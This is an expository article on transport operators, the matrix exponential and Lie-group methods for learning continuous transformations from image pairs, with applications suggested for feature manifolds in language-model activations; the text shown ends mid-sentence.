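# Transport operators and Lie-group models of continuous feature transformations

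## Features on curves and the matrices that move them

A transport operator is a matrix, learned from examples, that moves a vector along a curved path. The idea comes from computational neuroscience, where the vector is usually an image. When an object turns in front of a camera, thousands of pixel values change, but one number, the angle of the turn, accounts for the whole change. Culpepper and Olshausen (2009), in *Learning transport operators for image manifolds*, learned a set of these matrices from natural images that change over time and in scale, so that each change could be described by combining a few of them.

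Later work applied the method to the internal vectors of neural networks instead of pixels. In language models, some features, such as the day of the week or the number of characters on a line, seem to lie along curves in these vectors, so a matrix that moves points along curves is an obvious thing to try. Whether such a matrix fits is a harder question.

### Activation vectors and sparse codes

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called an activation vector, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts out as the token's embedding, a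 vector that represents the token itself. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. No coordinate axis is special, because if we rotate the whole space and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. There is therefore little reason to expect the fifth number in the list to mean anything by itself.

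The usual way to break such a vector into meaningful parts is older than transformers. A sparse code describes a signal x as

x = Φα

where the columns of Φ are a learned dictionary of patterns and α lists how much of each pattern goes into the sum. "Sparse" means that most entries of α are zero. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on α that favours few non-zero entries. For each image they found the best α with the dictionary held fixed, and then they nudged the dictionary to reduce the remaining error. On 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery, most of the 192 patterns in the dictionary turned into small, localised, oriented ones, much like those to which simple cells in the visual cortex respond. The dictionary may also hold more patterns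 than x has dimensions. Many different α then produce the same x, and the penalty decides among them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies this to activation vectors, but computes each code in a single pass through a small network instead of solving a new optimisation problem for every vector. In notation lightly adapted from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), the encoder is α = σ(Wₑx + bₑ) and the decoder is x̂ = W_d α + b_d, where W_d corresponds to Φ. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² plus a sparsity penalty. The function σ is often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. No coefficient can then be negative, so the SAE can add patterns but not subtract them.

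### Where a feature lies and how it moves

The SAE is based on the idea that each concept has its own direction in activation space and that the distance along that direction is the concept's strength. This suits concepts that are either present or absent, but it suits weekdays less well. Seven unrelated directions could record which day it is, but not that Tuesday is next to Wednesday or that Sunday leads back to Monday. Seven points arranged in a ring would represent both facts.

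A feature manifold is the curve or surface that a network's activations trace as one continuous property varies. In a footnote to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say that the term "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They observe that activations appear to lie on curved, low-dimensional structures, but whether these structures meet the strict geometric definition of a manifold remains open.

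In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps count of the characters on a line of text. They averaged the residual stream activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the 150 averages form a twisting curve, with 95% of its variance in six dimensions. A linear regression on the residual stream predicts the count very well (R² of 0.985), even though the curve is not straight. Ten features from a sparse dictionary cover the curve, each active over its own stretch and fading as the next becomes active. The count can therefore be described either by which features are active and how strongly, or by a position on the curve.

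Because there are only seven weekdays, the ring might be seven separate points rather than a continuous curve. Chris Olah proposed a test in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a continuous representation.

If a feature lies on a curve, describing where the curve runs is a separate task from describing the rule that moves a point along it. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a plain circle and found that the SAEs covered it with arcs, one for each dictionary element, and that more elements meant finer arcs. The arcs describe where the circle is, but nothing in the dictionary corresponds to "one seventh of a turn further on". If the days of the week are spaced evenly around the circle, moving from Monday to Tuesday lowers some coefficients and raises others, while moving from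 Thursday to Friday changes a different set, even though both moves are the same rotation. A description of the rule would give that rotation as a single operation that works anywhere on the circle.

### From a small step to the matrix exponential

Multiplying a vector x by a square matrix A gives another vector with the same number of entries, Ax, which can be read as the velocity at the point x. Wulf Rossmann's textbook chapter *The exponential map* describes this as a fluid in steady motion, with the matrix determining the current at every point. In a very short time dt, a particle drifts from x to x + Ax dt, or (I + A dt)x, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

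To cover a larger amount t, repeat the small step. Miao and Rao (2007), in *Learning the Lie Groups of Visual Invariance*, cut t into N equal parts and apply I + (t/N)A to the vector N times. As N grows, the result settles on the matrix exponential, exp(tA). In the language of calculus, the particle obeys

dx/dt = Ax, with the solution x(t) = exp(tA) x(0)

and exp(tA) stands for the series I + tA + t²A²/2! + t³A³/3! + … The series converges for every matrix, and the equation has no other solution from the same starting point, as Rossmann proves in a page or two. The matrix A is the generator of the movement.

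The most useful example has two rows and two columns:

J = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]

J sends the point (a, b) to (−b, a), which is at right angles to it. A particle whose velocity is always at right angles to its position goes round in a circle. Let it start at (1, 0) and travel for t = 2π/7, a seventh of a full turn or 51.43 degrees. A single big step overshoots badly: the particle ends up at 41.9 degrees and 1.34 times the original distance from the centre. Ten steps bring it to 51.3 degrees and 1.04 times the distance, a hundred to 51.43 degrees and 1.004. In the limit the drift outwards disappears. The series gives the same answer, because J² = −I, so its even terms add up to a cosine and its odd terms to a sine:

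exp(θJ) = [[cos θ, −sin θ], [sin θ, cos θ]]

This is the ordinary rotation by the angle θ. The failure of the single big step matters in practice because earlier models of image motion stopped at the first-order term and, as Miao and Rao point out, could account only for small transformations.

A model of real data will need several generators, say one for turning and one for growing. The transport operator model keeps a dictionary of them, A₁, A₂ and so on, and carries one point to another with exp(c₁A₁ + c₂A₂ + …). Most of the transformation coefficients c should be zero for any given pair of points, like the α of a sparse code. They can be negative, unlike the code of a ReLU SAE, because the model needs negative coefficients to reverse a movement.

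### Groups, orbits and the order of operations

One rotation of the plane followed by another is also a rotation, every rotation has an inverse that undoes it, and doing nothing is a rotation by zero degrees. The angle of rotation can also vary continuously. A family of transformations with these properties is called a Lie group, after the Norwegian mathematician Sophus Lie. Image shifts also form a Lie group, if one ignores what happens at the edge of the picture.

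Each Lie group has a Lie algebra, which *LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) defines in the standard way as the tangent space of the group at the identity. This is the set of velocities with which a path in the group can leave the identity, the transformation that changes nothing. For rotations of the plane, these velocities are the multiples of J, and the multiplier sets the speed and direction of the turn. The elements of the Lie algebra are called generators, and the matrix exponential turns them into finite transformations. The algebra is easier to work with than the group because one can add and scale generators like ordinary vectors, whereas the sum of two rotation matrices is in general not a rotation.

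For a single generator A, amounts add, so exp(sA) exp(tA) = exp((s + t)A), and exp(−tA) undoes exp(tA). The orbit of a point is the set of all points it reaches as t takes every real value. Under J, the origin stays fixed, and the orbit of any other point is the circle through it centered on the origin. Exactly one orbit passes through each point, so different orbits of the same generator never cross.

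A generator determines its orbits, but different generators can share the same orbits. For example, the matrix 2J traces the same circles as J at twice the speed. The ambiguity is far worse in a space of many dimensions, because a circle occupies only a plane, and two matrices that agree on that plane may act quite differently outside it. Finding a curve in a model's activations is therefore not enough to identify the generator that moves points along it.

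With two generators, order can matter. Generators A and B commute when AB = BA. Turning and uniform enlargement commute, so enlarging a picture and then turning it gives the same result as turning it first. Turning and stretching along one axis do not commute. If the point (1, 0) has its horizontal coordinate doubled and then makes a quarter turn anticlockwise, it goes to (2, 0) and then to (0, 2). If it makes the quarter turn first, it goes to (0, 1), where doubling has no effect because the horizontal coordinate is zero. The transport operator model puts both generators into one exponential, which turns and stretches the point at the same time and moves it to roughly (0.37, 1.45). Rossmann states the general rule that exp(sA + tB) equals exp(sA) exp(tB) for all s and t exactly when A and B commute. The transformation coefficients are rates at which several movements happen together, so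 when the generators don't commute, one cannot read the coefficients as a list of things to do one after another.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

We can place the seven days of the week at equal distances on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday at 51.43 degrees, and so on to Sunday at 308.57 degrees. This circle is idealised to make the arithmetic easy, and is not measured from any model. However, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found weekdays arranged in a circle inside language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

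The rule "next day" is then the single matrix exp((2π/7)J). It takes every day to its successor, including Sunday to Monday, and applying it seven times returns each day to its starting point. Rotating by half the angle moves each day to a point midway between it and the next.

The obvious rival is addition. Researchers often try to change a language model's output by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it runs, one form of what they call steering. So take the difference between Tuesday and Monday, which is about (−0.38, 0.78), and add it to each of the seven days:

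| Starting day | Angle of the next day | Where the addition lands |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 51° | 51°, radius 1.00 |
| Tuesday | 103° | 81°, radius 1.58 |
| Wednesday | 154° | 109°, radius 1.86 |
| Thursday | 206° | 136°, radius 1.76 |
| Friday | 257° | 165°, radius 1.32 |
| Saturday | 309° | 198°, radius 0.63 |
| Sunday | 0° | 0°, radius 0.25 |

Adding the difference between Monday and Tuesday gives the correct next day only for Monday. It moves Thursday, at 154 degrees, to about 136 degrees and 1.76 times the radius, which is off the circle and back toward Wednesday. This happens because the step from Thursday to Friday is the step from Monday to Tuesday rotated by 154 degrees, so the two steps point in nearly opposite directions. Addition follows dx/dt = v, with the same velocity everywhere, while a generator follows dx/dt = Ax, so the velocity turns as the point moves.

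Adding a separate difference vector for each day would also work, but a single rotation matrix moves all seven days, and every point between them, around the circle. For a property that lies along a straight line, a single fixed vector is the right tool.

The example carries over to a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane of the circle. The generator VJVᵀ generates a rotation of the part of the activation in that plane and leaves the rest unchanged, which matters because the residual stream holds much besides the weekday. The stream's arbitrary axes make no difference, because a change of axes a that turns the generator A into aAa⁻¹ also turns exp(A) into a exp(A) a⁻¹.

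In this example, one small matrix captures "the next day" completely, but J came from a textbook and the circle was drawn to fit it. With real data, the generator is unknown, and, as Miao and Rao stress, so is the distance each example has moved. The next questions are whether an algorithm can recover such matrices from data alone and, if it can, whether they describe anything that happens inside a transformer.

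## Learning generators from pairs of images

When a cup slides across a table, its image on the retina changes although the cup stays the same. A person who wants to pick it up has to know both what it is and where it is now. Many models of vision identify the object but lose information about its position. In 1947, for example, Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch proposed describing an image by averages over all its shifted or rotated versions. Such an average is the same wherever the cup stands, so it helps with recognition but gives no information about position. Miao and Rao add that the method would need a very large number of neurons to compute all the transformed versions.

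The model x₁ = exp(cA)x₀ represents both the image, x₀, and the change applied to it, cA. If we know A, we can search for the c that best maps one image to the next, and this c measures how far the object moved. At first, however, we have only pairs of images from before and after the change.

### Learning from small changes

Rao and Ruderman (1999), in *Learning Lie Groups for Invariant Visual Perception*, tried to learn A from such pairs. They assumed that each "after" image equals exp(cA)x₀ plus random noise. Fitting this equation directly is difficult because the error has many local minima, which are values of c that beat all their neighbours without being the best overall. Rao and Ruderman therefore trained only on tiny changes, for which the higher terms of the exponential series are negligible. What remains is the first-order approximation:

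x₁ − x₀ ≈ cAx₀

This is much easier to work with. If we know A, the best c is the one that brings cAx₀ closest to the observed change, and a short formula gives it. If we know c, finding A is ordinary linear regression. The algorithm alternates between the two, estimating c for the current pair and then adjusting A a little. Apart from a small term that stops A from growing, the adjustment is proportional to

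(x₁ − x₀ − cAx₀)(cx₀)ᵀ

The first bracket is the part of the change that A did not predict. Multiplying this column by a row gives a matrix. For positive c, its entry in row i and column j is large when pixel j was bright and pixel i then brightened more than predicted. Over many pairs, the same entry of A comes to reflect how the brightness of pixel j affects the change in pixel i. For a sideways shift, the change at a pixel depends on the slope of the brightness around it, so each row of A should become a small slope detector centred on its own pixel.

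Rao and Ruderman checked this on rows of 20 pixels with random brightness, shifted half a pixel left or right. After 50,000 pairs, every row of the learned matrix held the same pattern, shifted one pixel from the row above. The matrix was close to the one they had calculated by hand, up to an overall scale that no algorithm could recover, since doubling A and halving every c gives the same images. They also rotated small square images by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, in either direction. With the matrix learned from 5 × 5 images, the full exponential could rotate an image by up to 180 degrees, with minor flaws near the edges.

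The approximation limits which examples the algorithm can learn from, but the matrix it learns is the true generator and works for large movements too. Rao and Ruderman also used the exponential to measure how far an image had moved. They searched for the shift c from several starting values and kept the best result, which was 8.98 pixels for a true shift of 9.

Miao and Rao later described these experiments as semi-supervised, because the learning algorithm was given the amount of movement, c, for each training pair. It only had to find the generator A by regression, so the experiments do not show that it could learn A and c together.

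Bahroun, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2021), in *A Similarity-preserving Neural Network Trained on Transformed Images Recapitulates Salient Features*, agree that the method finds the right matrices and amounts, but object to it as a model of the brain. To adjust one synapse by this kind of rule, a neuron would need the activity of all the other output neurons, which it cannot access. They replaced the rule with one that uses only locally available signals, and their trained network combined at least three neighbouring pixels to detect motion, as the fly's motion detectors do.

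### Several generators at once

Miao and Rao attempted the harder problem, in which neither the generators nor the amounts are known. They made 20,000 pairs of 6 × 6 images. The first image in each pair had random pixels. They made the second by applying small amounts of horizontal and vertical shift, rotation, scaling and two kinds of stretching to the first, and adding some noise.

Miao and Rao first alternated between estimating the amounts and the generators, as Rao and Ruderman had proposed. The matrices had not converged by the end of the data and resembled none of the six true generators. They then tried expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for problems with hidden quantities. They replaced the single best guess for each c with a probability distribution over its possible values, and chose the generators that fit best on average over that distribution. This method converged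 quickly, but also produced the wrong matrices.

The images depend only on the sum c₁A₁ + c₂A₂ + … Suppose A₁ shifts a picture to the right and A₂ shifts it up. Generators for the two diagonal shifts can produce exactly the same sums with different coefficients, so both pairs fit the data equally well. Miao and Rao resolved this with principal component analysis, which treats each summed matrix as a long list of numbers and finds the perpendicular directions along which these lists vary most. With this step, the algorithm recovered all six generators with errors consistently below 1.5%.

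This works when the true generators are perpendicular to each other, as Miao and Rao assumed theirs were. In a footnote, they suggest a different statistical method for cases where nobody knows in advance whether the generators are perpendicular, as is usual with a new kind of data.

Miao and Rao also applied the algorithm to a real film, 15 aerial frames of a toy town with the camera moving slowly to the right. From 10,000 pairs of small patches, and without data on how far the camera moved, the algorithm learned a matrix similar but not identical to the calculated generator for a horizontal shift. Miao and Rao chose this film because consecutive frames differ very little, so it could not test the algorithm on large motions.

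### Why the approximation fails for large motions

We can see the problem by treating an image as a sum of waves of different lengths. Each wave has two coordinates, its cosine part and its sine part, and shifting the image rotates this pair around a circle. For a wave 20 pixels long, a one-pixel shift rotates the pair by 18 degrees. For a wave 4 pixels long, which carries finer detail, the same shift rotates it by 90 degrees.

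The exponential follows the circle, while the first-order approximation leaves it, as the single big step did in the earlier rotation example. The effect on the two waves is as follows:

| Length of wave | True shift | First-order shift | Change in contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 1 pixel | 0.97 pixels | × 1.05 |
| 20 pixels | 3 pixels | 2.41 pixels | × 1.37 |
| 4 pixels | 1 pixel | 0.64 pixels | × 1.86 |
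| 4 pixels | 3 pixels | 0.87 pixels | × 4.82 |

With a three-pixel shift, the coarse wave moves most of the way, but the fine wave moves less than one pixel and becomes almost five times as strong, which distorts a picture made of both. Culpepper and Olshausen show the same problem with an image of a blurred diagonal line, where the first-order version does poorly once the shift exceeds one pixel.

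Large motions also cause errors during learning. Suppose every training pair is a quarter turn anticlockwise in the plane. The first-order model can fit these pairs perfectly with the matrix J − I, where J is the generator of rotation and I is the identity. But this is the wrong generator, because exp(J − I) turns the plane by only 57 degrees and shrinks everything to 37% of its size. The error is small when the steps are small, and the spurious shrinking cancels completely if the examples turn equally in both directions by known amounts, as in Rao and Ruderman's experiment.

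The changes between frames of real video are not always small. In *An unsupervised algorithm for learning Lie group transformations*, Sohl-Dickstein, Wang and Olshausen (2010) criticize earlier work for relying on small changes, noting that Miao and Rao used the full exponential to estimate the amounts of transformation but only the linear approximation to learn the generators.

### A dictionary of generators

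Culpepper and Olshausen put the full exponential into the learning itself. They let A differ from one pair of images to the next, and build it each time from a shared dictionary of matrices Ψ₁, Ψ₂, … , Ψ_M:

A = Σₘ cₘΨₘ

An image with N pixels needs N × N matrices, so N² of them are enough to build any A whatsoever. Usually the dictionary is far smaller. The model then says that

x₁ = exp(A)x₀ + noise

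and learning consists of making the following quantity as small as possible over many pairs:

E = ½‖x₁ − exp(Σₘ cₘΨₘ)x₀‖² + (γ/2) Σₘ‖Ψₘ‖² + ζ Σₘ|cₘ|

The first term is the squared error between the predicted image and the real one. The second term penalises large generators. In it, ‖Ψₘ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The last term penalises the absolute size of the transformation coefficients (an L1 penalty). The weights γ and ζ set the strength of the two penalties.

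Neither penalty would work well alone. Only the products cₘΨₘ affect the image, so with only the coefficient penalty, the algorithm could keep shrinking the coefficients and enlarging the matrices to compensate. The Frobenius penalty on the matrices prevents this. Without the coefficient penalty, nothing would favour explaining a movement with one generator rather than ten.

The L1 penalty uses the absolute values of the coefficients, so it favours generators that match movements which tend to occur on their own. It does not require the generators to be perpendicular. In the earlier example of horizontal and vertical shifts, when an object moves one unit to the right, a generator for each axis gives coefficients of 1 and 0, whose absolute values sum to 1. With diagonal generators of the same size, both coefficients are 0.71 and the sum is 1.41. Rao and Ruderman's penalty squares the coefficients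 instead, which gives 1 in both cases, so it does not favour either pair.

If two movements always occur together in the data, the penalty does not favour learning a separate generator for each. The model may fail to separate them even when they sometimes occur apart. In *MANGO*, Ancelin, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise a later model that uses the same objective inside an autoencoder, because it often learns overlapping generators for distinct transformations.

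### What is sparse

In Culpepper and Olshausen's model, the sparse quantity is c, which describes what changed between two images. The image itself has no sparse code, unlike in Olshausen and Field's model, x = Φα. The vector x₀ is the raw list of pixel values, most of which may well be non-zero.

The dictionaries also differ: an element of Φ is a pattern with one entry per pixel, while an element of Ψ is a generator, a matrix that can act on any pattern. For an 11 × 11 patch, a pattern has 121 entries and a generator has 14,641. The same few coefficients could describe a face or a tree moving to the right, because the content is in x₀. Culpepper and Olshausen regarded working in pixels as a shortcoming, and suggested that sparse coding the image itself first might allow a more economical description of transformations.

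### How the fitting works

The algorithm begins with a dictionary of random matrices. For each pair of images, it sets the coefficients c to zero and searches for the values that minimise E, with the dictionary held fixed. Then it keeps those coefficients and moves the dictionary a small step in the direction that reduces E. The algorithm could in principle update both at once, but Ancelin and colleagues note that this can make training unstable.

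The step for each generator has a simple form:

change in Ψₘ = −η(cₘQ + γΨₘ)

Here η is the step size and Q is the derivative of the squared error with respect to A. Computing Q is the slow part because it requires differentiating a matrix exponential, which Culpepper and Olshausen do using the eigenvectors of A. But the same Q works for every generator. Each generator changes in proportion to its coefficient, so those that contribute most to the fitted transformation between the two images change the most.

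A generator that is not used has cₘ = 0, so only the second term is left and the generator is multiplied by 1 − ηγ. If it goes unused repeatedly, it shrinks exponentially. A smaller generator is also less likely to be used later, because a coefficient moves away from zero only if the reduction in squared error outweighs the penalty ζ, and a small matrix reduces the error only slightly per unit of coefficient. When a generator's norm drops below a threshold, the algorithm removes it from the dictionary.

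One can therefore start with too many generators and use the data to determine how many to keep. The number kept is the number that were useful under these penalties, which may differ from the number of distinct physical causes.

### Spheres, tori and filters

Culpepper and Olshausen wanted to learn a surface, and they contrast this with methods that assign each point in a dense cloud a position on a low-dimensional map. Such methods provide no function for placing a new point or moving along the surface. Both require going back to the stored training points, so in their words the result works as "a lookup table rather than being an abstraction of the data". A set of generators can move any point, including points outside the training data.

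Culpepper and Olshausen's simplest test used pairs of nearby points on a sphere in three dimensions. A 3 × 3 matrix has nine entries, so they gave the algorithm nine candidate generators, enough to build every possible A. After 10,000 updates, six had shrunk to a norm below 0.000001. The other three moved points around the sphere, and their orbits from six starting points, plotted together, traced out its surface. Making either penalty ten times stronger or weaker did not change the solution, though it could slow learning.

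A surface can need three generators even though it is two-dimensional. If a globe can turn only about two axes, both through the equator, small turns can move a point on the equator north or south, but no combination of them will move it a short way along the equator. That move requires a turn about the axis through the poles. With all three rotations, any point can move a short way in any direction.

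Those three matrices have 27 entries in total and replace an unlimited number of stored points. But they do not determine the sphere's radius. The same rotations move a point at radius 1 around one sphere and a point at radius 2 around another, so the model still needs a starting point on the intended sphere to set the radius.

For the torus, Culpepper and Olshausen used two independent angles, each tracing its own circle, and recorded the cosine and sine of each, which gives points in four dimensions. The learned generators again produced orbits that stayed on the surface. Both tests have known answers that a linear generator can represent exactly. They show that the algorithm finds the right solution when there is one, but not how well it handles surfaces without such a solution. Culpepper and Olshausen mention one, the Klein bottle, which their model could only approximate piece by piece.

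Their next experiment moved closer to real images. An oriented filter responds to stripes of one orientation at one place in the picture. Its complex form gives two numbers, which we can treat as a point in the plane. The point's distance from the origin measures how strong the stripes are, and its angle gives their position under the filter. As the stripes drift, the point moves around the origin. Cadieu and Olshausen had already built a model of motion on these strengths and angles in *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies* (2008).

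Culpepper and Olshausen took the responses of such filters to a natural film and trained on pairs one to four frames apart. They then estimated A from a short stretch of film and used the exponential to extrapolate beyond it. They report that in most cases the predicted path stayed close to the real one for several frames. None of the four learned generators had to drop out, because it takes four to build any 2 × 2 matrix. The experiment tests whether a single A stays valid for a while as the film continues. A stored set of past responses would not by itself give a next point. However, the evidence is thin, because they plot only three examples and give no overall measure of error.

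### Video patches

The main test used greyscale BBC video of Africa, filmed from a moving aircraft, so most of the motion came from the camera. Culpepper and Olshausen took 11 × 11 patches from pairs of neighbouring frames, avoiding the area near the horizon, where little moved, and learned 16 generators. The largest generator had the structure of a shift in the main direction of the camera's motion, although shifts were not built into the model.

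They then took 1,000 pairs of patches from a second video, estimated the coefficients for each pair, and extrapolated the resulting path to predict later frames. Five frames ahead, the average signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of the real image with the size of the error, was 7. When they replaced the exponential with its first-order approximation, the ratio fell to 5. Assuming no motion gave a ratio of 1.

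The first-order version therefore also achieves most of the improvement over leaving the patch unchanged. The exponential adds a smaller but clear gain, as we would expect over five frames. Because the test video was new, the generators must have captured something about how patches move that carried over to other footage, rather than just recording the training patches. However, both videos came from similar material, and most of the motion was of one simple kind.

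Culpepper and Olshausen tested whether the model could fully learn that simple kind of transformation by training a single generator on artificial shifts of one large frame. They moved the frame by a random distance of up to 3 pixels and cut out a 15 × 15 region before and after. New content enters at the edges of the region and can't be predicted from the old pixels, so they counted errors only in the central 9 × 9 pixels, leaving a 3-pixel margin on each side. The learned generator shifted natural images by up to 3 pixels with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 16. It could also fill in the frames between two given images by following the exponential a quarter, half or three quarters of the way.

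The generator has 50,625 entries, describes one direction of movement, and depends on the kind of image used in training. Ideally, the rule for moving right would be the same for every image, but Culpepper and Olshausen's matrix is that rule for natural images only. Natural images contain much less fine detail than coarse structure, so the training data had too little fine detail to determine how it should move. Culpepper and Olshausen warn that the operator will not properly shift an image with a very different mixture, such as random noise. Rao and Ruderman avoided this problem by training on random pixels, which contain detail at every scale, but researchers who use natural data cannot choose the mixture.

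Culpepper and Olshausen also trained the same algorithm to map blurred, enlarged 8 × 8 patches to the corresponding patches at the next finer scale. Of the 100 initial generators, 16 kept a meaningful size, and the reconstruction in their example had a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.60. Blurring destroys information, so no general rule could undo it. The generators can add plausible detail only because natural images are so regular. This result makes the method look flexible, but because sharpening is not a movement in the ordinary sense, it also means that a good fit does not by itself show that the data came from a smooth movement.

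Later researchers have reduced the number of entries by assuming more about the transformation. *Learning Lie Group Symmetry Transformations with Neural Networks* (2023) describes a generator with six numbers that all the images share, plus an amount of transformation for each pair. *Learning Conditionally Independent Transformations using Normal Subgroups in Group Theory* (2025) similarly learns how the coordinates of each pixel move, instead of how every pixel's brightness depends on every other's. Such a generator automatically moves fine and coarse detail by the same distance. However, it can only move pixels, so it cannot describe a change in lighting. It also has no direct use for an activation vector, whose entries have no positions in a picture.

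## Cost and local minima in learning the matrix exponential

Keeping the full exponential lets an algorithm learn from large motions, but it makes learning harder in two ways. First, adjusting a generator A requires the derivative of the error with respect to every entry of A, which can be very slow to compute through exp(A). Second, the algorithm has to search for the transformation coefficient, which measures how far each pair of images has moved, and the search can get stuck in a local minimum. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues addressed both problems by rewriting each generator in terms of its eigenvectors.

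### The cost of the gradient

For an image with N pixels, each of the N² entries of exp(A) can depend on each of the N² entries of A, so there are N⁴ derivatives. Each derivative takes about N² operations, so Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues estimate the total at N⁶. For a pair of 11 × 11 patches, that is about three trillion operations.

An eigenvector of A is a vector u that A simply multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue, so that Au = λu. If the columns of U are the eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the eigenvalues, then A = UΛU⁻¹. In the exponential series, each U⁻¹U in the middle cancels. For example, A² = UΛU⁻¹UΛU⁻¹ = UΛ²U⁻¹. The whole series therefore becomes

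exp(μA) = U exp(μΛ) U⁻¹

where μ is the transformation coefficient. The exponential of a diagonal matrix is easy to compute, because one only has to exponentiate each number on the diagonal.

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues learn U and Λ directly instead of A. The slowest step is then inverting U, which they estimate takes about N^2.4 operations, or 100,000 for the same patch. That exponent comes from inversion algorithms that are fast in theory. Ordinary routines need about N³ operations, or 1.8 million, still far below three trillion.

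However, N⁶ is a weak baseline. The error is a single number, so its gradient doesn't require computing all N⁴ derivatives separately. *Trivializations for Gradient-Based Optimization on Manifolds* (2019) gives a formula that obtains the whole gradient from one directional derivative, the rate at which the exponential changes when its matrix moves in one chosen direction. Al-Mohy and Higham (2009), in *Computing the Fréchet Derivative of the Matrix Exponential*, showed how to compute exp(A) and one such derivative together with about three times the computation needed for exp(A) alone. Culpepper and Olshausen had already reduced their gradient computation to between N² and N³ operations.

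The bigger reduction in computation comes from sharing work between pairs of images. Culpepper and Olshausen sum their generators before taking the exponential, and the sum has different eigenvectors for every set of coefficients, so their algorithm needs a new eigendecomposition for each pair at every step of the search. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues give each operator its own fixed eigenvectors, so U has to be inverted only once for all the pairs, and only the diagonal entries exp(μλ) differ between them. For 1,000 pairs of 121-pixel patches, this replaces 1,000 × N³ operations with roughly N³ + 1,000 × N², about a hundred times fewer. Monti, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Modeling of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Scalable Exact and Approximate Gradients*, obtain the same kind of reduction in models of evolution, where the same rate matrix applies to every branch of a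 family tree.

The new description does not fix the lengths of U's columns. Doubling a column of U and halving the matching row of U⁻¹ leaves A unchanged, so over many updates the columns can drift to extreme lengths and make the inversion inaccurate. To prevent this, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues rescale each column after every learning step to have the same power as its matching row.

### How a search goes wrong

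Suppose a texture made of two equally strong waves, one repeating every 20 pixels and the other every 4, shifts 3 pixels to the right. We look for the shift by starting at μ = 0 and moving in whichever direction lowers the error.

For the fine wave, a shift of 3 pixels to the right looks the same as a shift of 1 pixel to the left, which is closer to the starting point. The coarse wave gives the correct direction, but at the starting point its error changes only about a sixth as fast as the fine wave's. The search therefore goes left and stops near μ = −0.9, where a small step either way increases the error. The error there is about half its starting value, whereas at the true shift it would be zero.

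Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues demonstrate the problem by shifting a patch of white noise, in which every pixel has a random brightness, by three pixels. The error curve has many false minima. The problem also occurs with natural images. When Culpepper and Olshausen tested a known shift operator on film, a search starting from zero often settled on the wrong displacement.

One remedy is to start from many values and keep the best result, as Miao and Rao did. With six operators and ten starting values for each, trying every combination would take a million searches. Culpepper and Olshausen instead blurred both frames, found the best shift, and used it as the starting point for a search on less blurred frames. Two rounds of blurring were enough for their shift operator. This coarse-to-fine search works because blurring removes the fine waves first, but it needs an image, because blurring mixes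 each pixel with its neighbours.

### Blurring along the movement

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues blur the operator itself. Instead of moving the image by exactly μ, they average the results of moving it by many amounts around μ, weighted by a bell curve of width σ. The average has a simple form:

T(μ, σ) = U exp(μΛ) exp(½Λ²σ²) U⁻¹

The only new factor is exp(½Λ²σ²). To see its effect, take an imaginary eigenvalue λ = iω. Since exp(iωμ) = cos ωμ + i sin ωμ, this eigenvalue describes a turn of ω radians for each unit of μ. Squaring it gives −ω², so the new factor is exp(−½ω²σ²), a number below 1 that shrinks very quickly as ω grows. For a shift measured in pixels, ω is 0.31 for the 20-pixel wave and 1.57 for the 4-pixel wave. The effect on the texture is as follows:

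| Blur σ | Strength of coarse wave | Strength of fine wave | Direction of search from μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1.00 | 1.00 | left (wrong) |
| 1 pixel | 0.95 | 0.29 | left (wrong) |
| 2 pixels | 0.82 | 0.007 | right |

With a blur of 2 pixels, the fine wave has almost disappeared and the error falls all the way from μ = 0 to μ = 3.

The algorithm searches for μ and σ together. While the two images are badly aligned, more blur can reduce the error, because a faint wave in the wrong place adds less error than a strong one. Once they line up, blur only weakens the match, and the search reduces σ again. This can fail on the two-wave texture. If the search starts from μ = 0 with a blur of only 0.2 pixels and follows the slope, it still ends up near μ = −0.9, because it reaches the false minimum before the blur has grown enough.

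This blur follows the movement that A describes. A shift operator smears the image in the direction of the shift, and an operator that rotates one corner smears only that corner, in arcs. The formula doesn't refer to neighbouring pixels, so it could also be applied to an activation vector. But the method depends on the eigenvalues being mostly imaginary. A real eigenvalue describes growth or decay, and its square is positive, so the averaging strengthens that component instead of damping it. The method therefore produces no blur for an operator that brightens a picture.

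Cohen and Welling (2014) report in *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups* that adaptive smoothing makes it possible to learn from large transformations. Other methods have no coefficient to search for. *Continuous Symmetry Discovery and Enforcement Using Infinitesimal Generators of Multi-parameter Group Actions* (2025) looks for directions of movement that leave a given function unchanged. One can check this without taking a finite step, but the method does not measure how far one particular point has moved to reach another.

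### A penalty on distance

To combine several operators, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues apply them one after another:

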